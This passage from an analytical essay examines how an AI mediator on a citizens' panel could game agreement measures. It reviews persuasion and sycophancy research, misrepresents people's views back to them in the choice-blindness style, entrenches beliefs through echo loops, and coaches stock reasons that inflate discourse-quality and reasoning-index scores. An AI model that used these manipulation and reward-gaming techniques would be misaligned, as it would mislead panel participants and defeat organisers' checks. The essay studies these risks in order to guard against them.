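A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect. So well over half of it had faded by about the time the invented hen-cage panel would hold its retest.

Later work complicates the comparison between training methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. They first trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests, then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and finally trained it to prefer arguments that had changed earlier readers' attitudes more. Neutral texts produced an attitude change of 0.056 on their scale. Fine-tuning raised the model's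 average from 0.103 to 0.178, and preference training raised it only to 0.185, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

This is roughly the reverse of the earlier result, but the studies differ too much to say that either is wrong. Dalmiere and colleagues used the same data for both later stages, so the model may have had little left to learn from preference training. Their fine-tuning also started from a model trained to write like a conspiracy website, so some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning to write a normal argument. They didn't preregister the study, the data violated assumptions of their main statistical test, and participants read texts instead of having conversations. The larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues deserve more weight as evidence about a mediator that talks with people, but not about one that only writes statements.

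Evidence is mixed on whether knowing about the person being persuaded helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added only 0.43 points, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies with gains of about 3 points and others with little or none. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to training a persuader directly on a measure of belief. A second language model plays the person to persuade. After each turn, the researchers ask it three questions and convert the probabilities of its answers into a reward, so that the persuader learns which turns helped. If one of the questions were whether the simulated person would still agree after hearing a rebuttal, this method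 would train the persuader for rebuttal resistance.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments rewarded a system for any of the four agreement markers. Someone may have tried this, perhaps inside a company, but for now the case that an AI would game these markers has to rest on related results.

| Study | Who reacted | What training or selection favoured | Told to persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|
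| Wen and colleagues | 45 real evaluators | Predicted approval, or passing simple tests | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Thumbs-up ratings | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated users | Emotional reactions | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 real people | Predicted change of belief | Yes |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | 835 real people | Arguments that had moved earlier readers | Yes |
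| Liu and colleagues | Simulated persuadees | Measured beliefs | Yes |

An experiment to settle the matter would need to use real people, reward the system for scoring well on a marker, and not instruct it to influence anyone. Such a system would probably find some way to game the marker, since the models in the first row of the table learned to convince real evaluators without being instructed to. It is less certain that the system would do so by changing how people think, because the only evidence that systems influence behaviour without instructions comes from simulated users in an artificial setting.

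Delay is another reason for doubt. A thumbs-up arrives within minutes, but a retest takes weeks, and Williams and colleagues found training unstable when they extended conversations to as many as ten turns. A reward model could avoid the delay by predicting the retest from the conversation. But at one conversation per person, matching the 56,283 conversations behind the persuasion reward model would take about 560 panels of 100 people. Most organisers could only compare a few versions of a mediator and keep the best, whereas a company with millions of users could collect enough data in an afternoon.

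### Before or after?

Even clear evidence that a mediator changed people wouldn't prove that it gamed anything, because people deliberate partly in order to change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize the difficulty. In the standard mathematical model of decision-making over time, an AI maximizes a sum of rewards from a fixed function R, which depends on the situation s and the action a at each step. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change:

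Total reward = sum over steps t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

The same action can now earn different rewards under different values of θ, the judge's state of mind, so someone has to decide whether to use the value at the start, at each step or at the end.

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. By his current standards, he rates the first one at −100 points. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further theory at 100 points and wants the AI to continue. No course of action is best by both his original and his new standards.

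| Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's at each step | Converts him if there are at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one step |
| Both versions of Bob, each with a veto | Leaves him alone |

An AI judged by Bob's initial views would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one. Relying on initial views can even push people into states they dislike. Derek, another example from Carroll and colleagues, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an AI that honours his original ambition would keep him writing. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or can make an AI so cautious that it does nothing useful.

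They compare ordinary RLHF to the third row of the table, because people rate an output after it has affected them. Agreement markers have the same weakness, since the hen-cage panel takes all its measurements after the mediation. Judging the outcome by people's original views would be no better, since it would count every honest change of mind as a failure.

Measuring later doesn't solve this either. Carroll and colleagues show that scoring an AI over a longer period can expose tricks that wear off, such as clickbait that makes readers trust a website less. But they also prove, for a simple case in which a person can move from one state of mind to another but never return, that influencing the person raises the AI's score over a long enough period if their ratings afterwards average higher than any the AI could earn without doing so. A four-week retest would therefore discourage a mediator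 from using flattery that people forget within days, but could encourage it to entrench their views permanently.

Under Fishkin's idea of considered judgment, the later view takes priority only if people reached it in the right way, and the markers don't record how they reached it. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose story can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence seems desirable. An organiser could instead apply the veto in the last row of the table by asking participants beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept. Probably many would agree to hear the best objection to their view, and few would agree to let a mediator tell them that only the badly informed disagree. But an egg producer who came to defend his cages might refuse anything that could change his mind, and under a strict veto the mediator could not then try to change it.

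## How could an AI make views pass a retest?

Organisers use retests to tell settled views from answers people made up on the spot. A person who has weighed hens' welfare against the price of eggs has reasons to come back to, so their answer should stay the same unless they learn something new. A repeated answer is therefore some evidence that the person held a view in the first place.

Passing a retest is much weaker evidence that the person thought about the view. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) mentions a study in which party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades. Some of those voters may have reconsidered their party before every election and others never, but a retest would score them all as perfectly stable. Dogmas may even pass more often than considered views, since someone who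 has considered a question might come across a good reason to change their mind within the month.

In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol examined whether certainty and ambivalence (having reactions both for and against something) predict how stable an attitude is. Earlier research gave mixed support to each on its own. Among registered Florida voters asked about abortion, how well certainty predicted stability depended on how ambivalent people were. An AI that only made people more certain might therefore affect those with mixed feelings differently from those without. The study only shows prediction, so it doesn't establish that making someone more certain would make their view last.

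### Saying it again

The simplest way to raise retest stability is to get people to repeat themselves. A mediator could ask each endorser to restate their position, post it where the rest of the panel can read it, and quote it back to them shortly before the retest. People may then repeat the answer they remember just to save effort or avoid looking inconsistent.

Repetition may also change what people believe. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment in which people argued aloud for an estimate, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. They were more likely to adopt the estimate than people who hadn't argued for it, and more confident in their attitude. After choosing between options, people also tend to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, according to research that Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) review in *Manipulation Detection and Preference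 Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*.

People can even adopt a view because someone tells them they already hold it. The evidence comes from studies of choice blindness, in which researchers secretly change a person's answer and ask them to explain the new one. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg reversed two answers on a survey of moral opinions, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one reversal (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012). During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues found that people detected no more than 22 percent of altered political answers (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013).

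Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such views last. They asked 140 people at Lund University in Sweden to mark their agreement with 12 policy proposals on a line from 0 to 100. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted 51.6 percent of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of these ratings that were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer.

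| Answer shown back | After a few minutes | After about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered but corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% |

Half of the participants only had to confirm the answers, while the others also had to explain them. Accepting a false answer moved the next rating further than correcting it did, by about 17 points among those who only confirmed and about 26 points among those who also explained. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the results.

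A mediator could use this effect without falsifying a survey. It summarises what each person said, so it could turn "I suppose cages are hard to defend" into "you support a ban" before anyone has recorded an answer. If it then asked the person to explain this position, they might supply the reasons themselves.

But the table also shows that a retest catches some of this. Many of the false attitudes were gone within a week, as was the change in preference when Taya and colleagues swapped people's choices between faces. If a mediator misrepresented people's views to them once, many of them would probably no longer hold the false view by the fourth week unless it repeated the claim.

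In the first experiment, explaining their real answers did not make people's answers measurably more stable. Few people changed sides on these answers anyway, so there was little room for improvement. Repetition may do more for people who have no settled view. The effects may also vary by country. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, whereas the Swedish researchers did find a change.

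### Certainty without evidence

An AI could also make people more certain of the positions they already hold. Chatbots can already do this through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and validate their views, often by sacrificing accuracy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this effect with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version validated their views on gun control, one questioned them, and one had no special instructions. A control version talked about cats and dogs.

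*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version of the chatbot raised people's certainty by 4.04 percentage points and the extremity of their attitudes by 2.68. The questioning version lowered extremity by 2.28 points. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated flattery from facts and found that one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the more extreme views, while flattery made the conversation more enjoyable. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what they heard.

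The effects are small, and GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity. Participants gave their ratings just before and after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the extra certainty would last until a retest. But selecting mediators for retest stability would tend to make them more sycophantic if sycophancy raised their scores. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that even one sycophantic exchange about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were right.

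One-sided facts look like evidence, so it may seem odd to say that certainty rises without any. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. An honest source draws its facts from the world, whatever the user believes. A sycophantic one takes the user's hypothesis, h\*, and draws facts that would be likely if h\* were true. A user who doesn't know this updates by Bayes' rule as usual:

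p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is the user's confidence in a hypothesis before seeing the data d, and p(h | d) is their confidence afterwards. The data tend to favour h\*, so the user becomes increasingly certain of it. But each user arrived at their h\* before the conversation, and the chatbot only confirms it. Individuals therefore become certain of different hypotheses, but the average belief in each hypothesis across many users doesn't change, so the group learns nothing about the world.

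Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers are even. They guessed three times, rated their confidence each time, and received more examples from GPT-5.1 between guesses. With the standard chatbot, confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 and only 5.9 percent of people found the rule. A version instructed to give examples that fitted people's guesses had similar results. When the examples were random even numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points but 29.5 percent found the rule.

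More people in the random condition left without giving a final confidence rating, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Still, an organiser who picked the chatbot that left people more settled would have chosen the one that helped them less.

The puzzle is abstract, and other evidence is more favourable to chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Their chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot. Their confidence rose slightly, and so did their accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence, but still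 didn't leave people further apart than having no chatbot.

The likely explanation is that the chatbot also raised considerations people had overlooked, whereas in the puzzle it could only supply examples. Ordinary sycophancy may therefore do less harm to a panel than the puzzle suggests. Neither experiment tested a chatbot that had learned to keep people's answers from changing.

### Two ways to get 78 of 84

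We can apply Batista and Griffiths's model to the hen-cage panel. If all 100 people start out 84 percent confident that a ban is right, and each says yes with that probability, about 84 will say yes.

Now suppose the mediator sends each person three facts before the retest. If a ban is right, each fact has an 80 percent chance of favouring it; if a ban is wrong, the chance is 20 percent. An honest mediator draws the facts from the world. A sycophantic one draws each person's facts as if their first answer were correct. If people update by Bayes' rule and again answer in proportion to their confidence, the expected results are:

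| Facts sent before the retest | Endorsers who repeat their answer (of 84) | Dissenters who repeat theirs (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 3 |
| Honest, and a ban is right | 78 | 1 |
| Honest, and a ban is wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Chosen to fit each person's answer | 78 | 10 |

Honest evidence produces a result of 78 only if a ban is right, but sycophantic evidence produces it whether or not a ban is right. Because the organisers retested only the 84 endorsers, they can't tell whether those people learned something or just heard their own answer confirmed.

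Retesting the 16 dissenters would help distinguish honest evidence from sycophancy, because honest evidence for a ban would change most of their minds and sycophancy would entrench most of them. But a mediator could send everyone facts that favour a ban, whether or not a ban is right. That would produce the same 78 and 1 as honest evidence does when a ban is right. To rule this out, someone would have to check what the mediator sent and what it left out.

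### Hearing one's own view back

People can read a lot about hens in four weeks. A mediator that stays available could suggest articles and answer questions, and people tend to ask in ways that make it easy to give them one-sided reading. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people search for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" depending on what they already think, and don't correct for the skewed results.

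*AI Pandering* reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models played users with different politics who never stated their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users, and moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The audit did not test how real readers respond. Together with the finding by Rathje and colleagues about one-sided facts, the audit makes it plausible that an AI could stabilise views in this way.

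The mediator also learns from the panel. It reads everyone's opinions, condenses them and sends back the result, which people may mistake for independent confirmation of what they told it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse this kind of loop mathematically. In their model, N agents, which can be people or AI systems, try to estimate an unknown number μ. At each step, every agent takes a noisy measurement and combines its own evidence with the beliefs that others report. An agent's precision q, which is one divided by the variance of its belief, measures how sure it is. For all the agents together, it changes as follows:

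q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

Here p is the precision agents get from their own measurements, and W is a trust matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the weight agent i gives to agent j's belief. This weight is 0 if i ignores j and 1 if i takes j's belief at face value. Agents treat everything they hear as new evidence, even though some of it is their own earlier belief coming back to them.

What happens next depends on the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In the long run, this is roughly the factor by which each step multiplies the weight of a belief in circulation. If it is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's belief converges on μ. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the agents' own evidence only grows linearly, so early errors become permanent. At least one agent then has zero probability of converging on the truth, and if W is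 invertible this applies to all of them. (The theorem as printed refers to the agents' private estimates, which would converge anyway, but the proof concerns their combined beliefs.)

For one AI and N − 1 users who don't talk to each other, lock-in occurs if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI. With 100 users, weights of 0.11 are enough, since the product is 1.21 and the spectral radius is its square root, 1.1. After 100 steps, the echo of a first belief has grown nearly 14,000-fold, while each user has only 100 times as much evidence of their own. These users could pass any number of retests while being wrong.

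Large groups don't automatically meet the condition. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI knows independently of its users. In the model, users never talk to a friend who disagrees or notice that the AI is repeating what they said. The theorem also describes what happens after infinitely many steps, whereas a panel may exchange messages with its mediator only a few times.

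Evidence that lock-in occurs in practice is mixed. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an AI authority that could read their beliefs. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people's views gathered near one extreme on each of four topics. But the instructions described the authority as an expert and required an unambiguous stance, which may partly explain the result.

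Qiu and colleagues also analysed real conversations by 167,062 chatbot users. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. Model updates seemed to reduce variety, but when the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline. Even a clear decline would show only that people were talking about fewer topics, not that they held their views more firmly.

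### Changing the retest

Organisers could reword the question to make the retest harder to pass without thinking. After first asking whether to ban cages, they could ask whether farmers should be free to keep using them, so that a supporter of the ban has to answer no. Someone who only remembers saying yes would then contradict themselves. But a mediator rewarded for consistent answers to the reworded question would probably rehearse the conclusion with people in several phrasings, which wouldn't require them to think any more about hens. Some people with settled views would also misread the new question and fail.

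Low confidence ratings might help identify borrowed views. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. But an optimizer rewarded for confident answers could become more sycophantic.

Another option is a period without the AI before the retest, which prevents last-minute reminders and gives weak influences time to fade, as many of the false attitudes did in the Swedish experiments. Other influences would survive a month. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, describes a study of over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Six-minute conversations with a chatbot moved supporters of one candidate about two to four points towards the other, and the effects were weaker but still detectable after a month. A delayed retest therefore rewards whichever influence lasts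 longest. A mediator could also use its last conversation to recommend a newsletter or a group of like-minded people, and the organisers can't stop people from asking another chatbot about hens in the meantime.

A more demanding option is to give people new information before the retest. An independent team could prepare two accurate findings, one that strengthens the case for a ban and one that weakens it, and the organisers could give each to a random half of the panel. The two halves should then differ somewhat in their views if people hold considered views, and differ more if the findings are strong, but they should hardly differ if those views are dogmas. The number puzzle offers some support for this approach, since examples that didn't depend on people's guesses greatly reduced their misplaced confidence.

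The mediator's response would depend on what organisers rewarded. If they still rewarded unchanged answers, it could prepare people to dismiss the findings, much as it might prepare them for counterarguments. If they rewarded changed answers, it could teach people to agree with whatever they had read last. Organisers would therefore have to decide beforehand how far each finding should move a reasonable person. That is hard for a question like hen cages, because people who care more about hens than about egg prices can reasonably respond less to news about prices.

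### Teaching and entrenching

One could object that an AI that makes views more stable may simply be teaching people. People wouldn't usually call it gaming when a physics teacher, who also wants pupils to give the same answer next month, has them repeat it, explain it aloud and review it before the exam.

Views can sometimes pass a retest because people have become better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became both more confident and more accurate, and in the panel calculation an honest mediator could raise the retest score to 78 by informing people. An AI's methods also don't reliably show whether it is informing or misleading people, since reminders and repetition can fix a true belief in memory as well as a false one.

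A good teacher and a sycophantic mediator can both make views stable, but only the teacher's results depend on the evidence. If a textbook turned out to be wrong, the teacher's students would start giving different answers, whereas the mediator would stabilise whatever each person happened to believe. Some schooling, such as making children learn a creed by heart, also produces stable views regardless of the evidence, and those views deserve the same suspicion.

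Organisers could test for this difference with a practice question that has a known answer and divides the panel. If people who start with the wrong answer become as stable in their views as people who start with the right one, the mediator is entrenching them. The test would be less informative about the real question, because whether to ban cages has no known correct answer. A mediator might also behave well on practice questions and differently afterwards, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues behaved well with most users and badly with the few who rewarded it.

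## How could an AI coach people in stock reasons?

Organisers ask people why they hold a view in the hope of learning what it depends on. An AI could supply the answer in advance by teaching people a stock reason, a ready-made justification that they can repeat but that their view does not depend on. Suppose the mediator on the hen-cage panel tells everyone that caged hens cannot nest and that most shoppers could afford more expensive eggs. Four weeks later, all 84 endorsers could write down two relevant reasons for a ban, including those who endorsed it only because their neighbours did.

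An AI could come to coach people in stock reasons without anyone planning it. If organisers kept whichever format of group statement led people to list the most reasons, they would probably end up with one that closes with two short, memorable reasons. People could copy those reasons, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often chose the group statement over their own paragraph.

How much coaching raises the score depends on whether organisers count people's reasons, grade their arguments, or compare their reasons with their preferences.

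### Counting reasons

In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) proposed counting the relevant reasons people can give for their own opinion, plus those they think opponents might have. Each reason earns one point, according to the wiki page *Argument repertoire*. Someone who supports a ban on caging hens because hens need to nest and to spread their wings, and who knows that opponents worry about egg prices, scores 3.

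Asking people for the other side's reasons makes it harder to score well by repeating slogans. Cappella and colleagues found the measure reliable. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, people with higher scores were more likely to attend and contribute to online discussion groups. Those who took part also tended to score higher on the issues they had discussed.

These people had presumably picked up their reasons from news and conversation. A mediator could instead send everyone a card with four reasons for a ban and four against, which would raise their scores to 8 as soon as they read it. Knowing the other side's reasons would then no longer suggest that someone had listened to an opponent. Price, Cappella and Nir used a survey of 1,684 Americans in *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?* to examine whether disagreement in conversation widens people's understanding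 of others' perspectives. If everyone on the panel had been given the card, researchers couldn't answer that question by counting reasons.

Schools have the same problem. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, calls it score inflation when pupils' test scores improve more than their mastery of the subject. A test samples a small part of a subject, so teachers under pressure can coach pupils in that part. Similarly, an open question about hen cages samples a person's thinking about farming, animals and prices. A person with the card might list eight reasons about hens but have nothing to say about crates for pigs, although most of the same considerations apply.

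Organisers could refuse to count any reason that appeared in the mediator's messages. But this would also penalize people who read a good argument there and accepted it. And the mediator could word the same reason differently for each person, so that 84 people repeating it would seem to be thinking for themselves.

### Grading arguments

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) grades what people say in a discussion. Its original version has six dimensions, and Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis, gives detailed scoring rules for three of them:

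| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0: a bare assertion | 3: several premises with explicit links |
| Respect for groups | 0: derogates a social group | 2: affirms a group's dignity or contribution |
| Counterarguments | 0: ignores opposing positions | 2: engages with the opponents' reasons |

A coach can work backwards from these rules. For example, the mediator could suggest this contribution: "Caged hens cannot nest, and animals suffer when they cannot do what they are driven to do. Since avoidable suffering is wrong, cages should go. Farmers feed the country and are right to worry about the cost, but a ten-year transition would spread it out." This would plausibly earn all seven points no matter who read it out or whether they believed it.

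It would also compare well with what politicians say. Two trained coders applied Liu's rules to 200 contributions from the UK House of Commons. One gave the top score for justification to 9.5 percent of them and the other to 0.5 percent. They disagreed more about counterarguments, where one gave the top score to 47.5 percent and the other to 1 percent.

Liu also had four language models apply the rules. Their combined scores agreed with the lead coder's about as closely as the second coder's did, and Liu concludes that the models could replace human coders for justification and respect. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two humans agreed on justification at 0.78 by Liu's main statistic but at only 0.12 by the more common weighted kappa. The two figures differ because the coders gave most contributions similar middling scores. Automated scoring would also make coaching easier,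 since a mediator could use a similar model to score thousands of suggested contributions before sending one to anybody.

Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list the substance of arguments and the sincerity of speakers among the DQI's blind spots. Sincerity matters most for coaching, because a coached speaker may recite an excellent argument that their view doesn't depend on.

### Comparing reasons with preferences

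The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) doesn't require people to put reasons into words. They rate some 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a handful of policies. On the hen-cage panel, one consideration might be "A hen that cannot nest suffers", and the policies might include an immediate ban, a ban in ten years and larger cages. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate and how strongly their rankings of the policies correlate. They then combine the gaps between these correlations:

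DRI = 1 − (2/n) × sum over the n pairs of |correlation on considerations − correlation on preferences|

The DRI is based on the idea that people who share an understanding of an issue should differ about what to do only as much as they differ about what matters. If two people disagree about the considerations and disagree equally about the policies, there is no gap between their correlations. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) therefore make clear in *How Deliberation Happens* that the DRI does not measure consensus.

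Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe have the correlations in the first row of the table below. Each cell gives the correlations for Anna and Ben, Anna and Chloe, and Ben and Chloe, in that order. The gaps are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 1.6, or about −0.07. The other rows show how an AI could change the score.

| What the AI teaches | Considerations | Preferences | DRI |
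|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | −0.07 |
| The same answers to everyone | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| One package of answers to Anna and Ben, and the reverse to Chloe | 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Considerations that fit each person's existing preferences | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 1 |

Teaching everyone the same answers is the crudest method, and organisers might notice that all disagreement had disappeared. The other two methods leave disagreement in place. Political parties already use something like the method in the third row when they give supporters a policy along with the arguments for it. In the last row, the AI only rearranges the reasons people give, without changing anyone's mind about what to do.

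Niemeyer and colleagues considered whether something other than reasoning could explain high scores. The DRI rose in 16 of their 19 deliberative forums. In a forum about a road through an Australian rainforest, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. They accept that the score would rise if people conformed on both considerations and preferences, or adopted an expert's framework without noticing. They doubt that this happened, because participants filled in the surveys privately and heard advocates for different sides. In the plots the researchers examined, people who still disagreed had also moved towards consistency.

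This is a good defence of forums run by people, but it applies less well to an AI mediator. Advocates for different sides would contradict one another, whereas a mediator could talk to each participant alone and become the common source of everyone's framework. The packages in the third row would also produce the pattern that reassured Niemeyer and colleagues, in which people go on disagreeing but do so consistently. Niemeyer and colleagues add that nothing is wrong with accepting an expert's framework after reflection, which is fair, but the DRI doesn't measure whether people reflected.

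An optimizer rewarded for the DRI could also game the score if it were allowed to choose the considerations. Researchers normally draw these from interviews and the media, which takes a lot of work. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) describes a method for having a language model write them from news articles. An optimizer doing this job could include many considerations that nearly repeat the policies, such as "The time for cages is over." People's ratings of the considerations would then match their rankings of the policies without anyone having been coached.

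### The formula and its flaws

Recent papers present the DRI in different ways. The formula above comes from Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*. Niemeyer and colleagues describe it geometrically. They plot each pair of people as a point, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on preferences along the other, and measure how far it lies from the diagonal on which the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by √2. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, writes the index as

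DRI = (λ − 2 × average distance) / λ

and describes λ as the largest average distance that is theoretically possible for the group. The two formulas give the same score only if λ is √2/2, or about 0.71.

Flechtner gives the range of the score as −1 to 1, which is wrong for very small groups. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so the gap between two correlations can be as large as 2, and a single pair of people can score −3. If three people rate every consideration alike but rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB, each pair has a correlation of −0.5 on preferences, and the group's DRI is −2. This hardly matters for real panels, whose scores are rarely far below zero.

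More seriously, people can score well by answering at random. If two correlations are both close to zero, the gap between them is small, and a small gap counts as consistency. In Veri's simulations, random answers averaged 0.394 with 30 people and 0.677 with 100. The second score is higher than the rainforest forum's after deliberation.

The score depends on group size because Veri's simulations split each group in half and correlate every consideration with every policy across the people in each half. More people bring random correlations closer to zero, which raises the score. Niemeyer and colleagues instead correlate people with one another, so their score depends on the length of the survey rather than the size of the group. By a standard approximation, random answers to 30 considerations would score about 0.1 with five policies and about 0.4 with ten. An organiser using this version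 could therefore raise a confused panel's score just by adding policies to the ranking.

Veri proposes giving less weight to a pair of correlations when neither exceeds 0.2 in size, with the weight falling to zero as both approach zero. In the simulations, this lowered the score for random answers to 0.132 with 30 people and −0.094 with 100. The printed formula multiplies the distance by the weight, which would raise the score, so the simulations presumably used a different calculation. The correction made little difference on five real panels.

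It wouldn't help against coaching, though, because coached answers correlate strongly, and strong correlations keep their full weight. All three kinds of coaching in the table would still score 1. Veri acknowledges that the simulations covered only random answers, not other patterns such as agreeing with statements whatever their content.

### Discussions without people

An AI could probably write answers that score well on the DQI without special training. In research that Flechtner summarises, groups of five AI models discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and completed the DRI survey before and after. The models came from five leading families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

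| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity of answers at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |

The discourse scores come from AQuA, an automated relative of the DQI, and the human discussions came from a European deliberative poll on other topics. The AI groups' discourse scored about as well as people's, but their answers became much less consistent than people's did. The AI groups also started with about a third of the diversity, measured as the average distance between two members' survey answers. Their gain in DRI was uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero.

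This is good evidence that fluent, respectful discussion can occur without the gain in consistency that the DRI is meant to detect. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because nobody had trained them to raise the DRI, and they saw their earlier answers when they filled in the second survey, which may have discouraged them from changing them.

A smaller experiment gave the models profiles based on real participants' answers, which made the groups more diverse than human ones, but their DRI still didn't rise. The models came to agree more about considerations but not about preferences, whereas people in the human assemblies converged more on preferences. Flechtner suspects that the models fitted their considerations to their preferences. If so, they were moving toward what the last row of the coaching table describes, but not far enough to raise their scores. The experiment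 included only 60 discussions on three topics, so its results are tentative.

Flechtner suggests that developers could try rewarding models during training for consistency between considerations and preferences. This might teach the models to reason together better, but a model could also learn which considerations go with which policies and recite them. If the same model later mediated between people, it would be well prepared to teach those people matching answers.

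### Do views depend on reasons?

Organisers who score reasons usually assume that asking for reasons improves people's views or at least shows what those views are based on. Blumenau (2023) contrasts two theories in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* In the first, people build their views from reasons, so thinking of more reasons should make their views more stable. In the second, people reach their views intuitively and find reasons afterwards, so listing reasons should change little.

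Blumenau asked 3,010 people in the UK for their positions on four political issues and repeated the questions a few months later. A random half had to explain their reasons before answering each time. This group took the task seriously, spending a median of 69 seconds on an issue before answering, compared with 6 seconds for the others. But the correlation between their first and second answers was just 0.007 higher than for the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Their views were also no less polarized. Their views on different issues became slightly more consistent with one another, but this didn't replicate in a fresh sample.

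These results favour the second theory but don't prove it. If respondents gained little from writing their reasons down because they had already thought the issues through, those who pay little attention to politics should have gained more, but Blumenau found no such pattern. The respondents also worked alone and came up with their own reasons, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a mediator supplies them. Reasons may matter more when the view itself came from someone else, since explaining an altered answer strengthened its effect in the Swedish experiments.

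Stock reasons may also matter more when other people hear them. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to code 6,232 statements by 617 participants in 116 online discussion groups. When members of a group spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it, and the link was stronger if they backed up what they said. The link also held, a little more weakly, for people who had not spoken on the topic. It was not comparably stronger when statements contained something new.

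The study is observational, so it can't show that the justifications caused the change. But if they did, stock reasons could persuade as well as original ones. A mediator that coached a few talkative members of each group could influence the rest without sending them anything, and the coached reasons would seem to come from fellow citizens.

### Borrowed reasons

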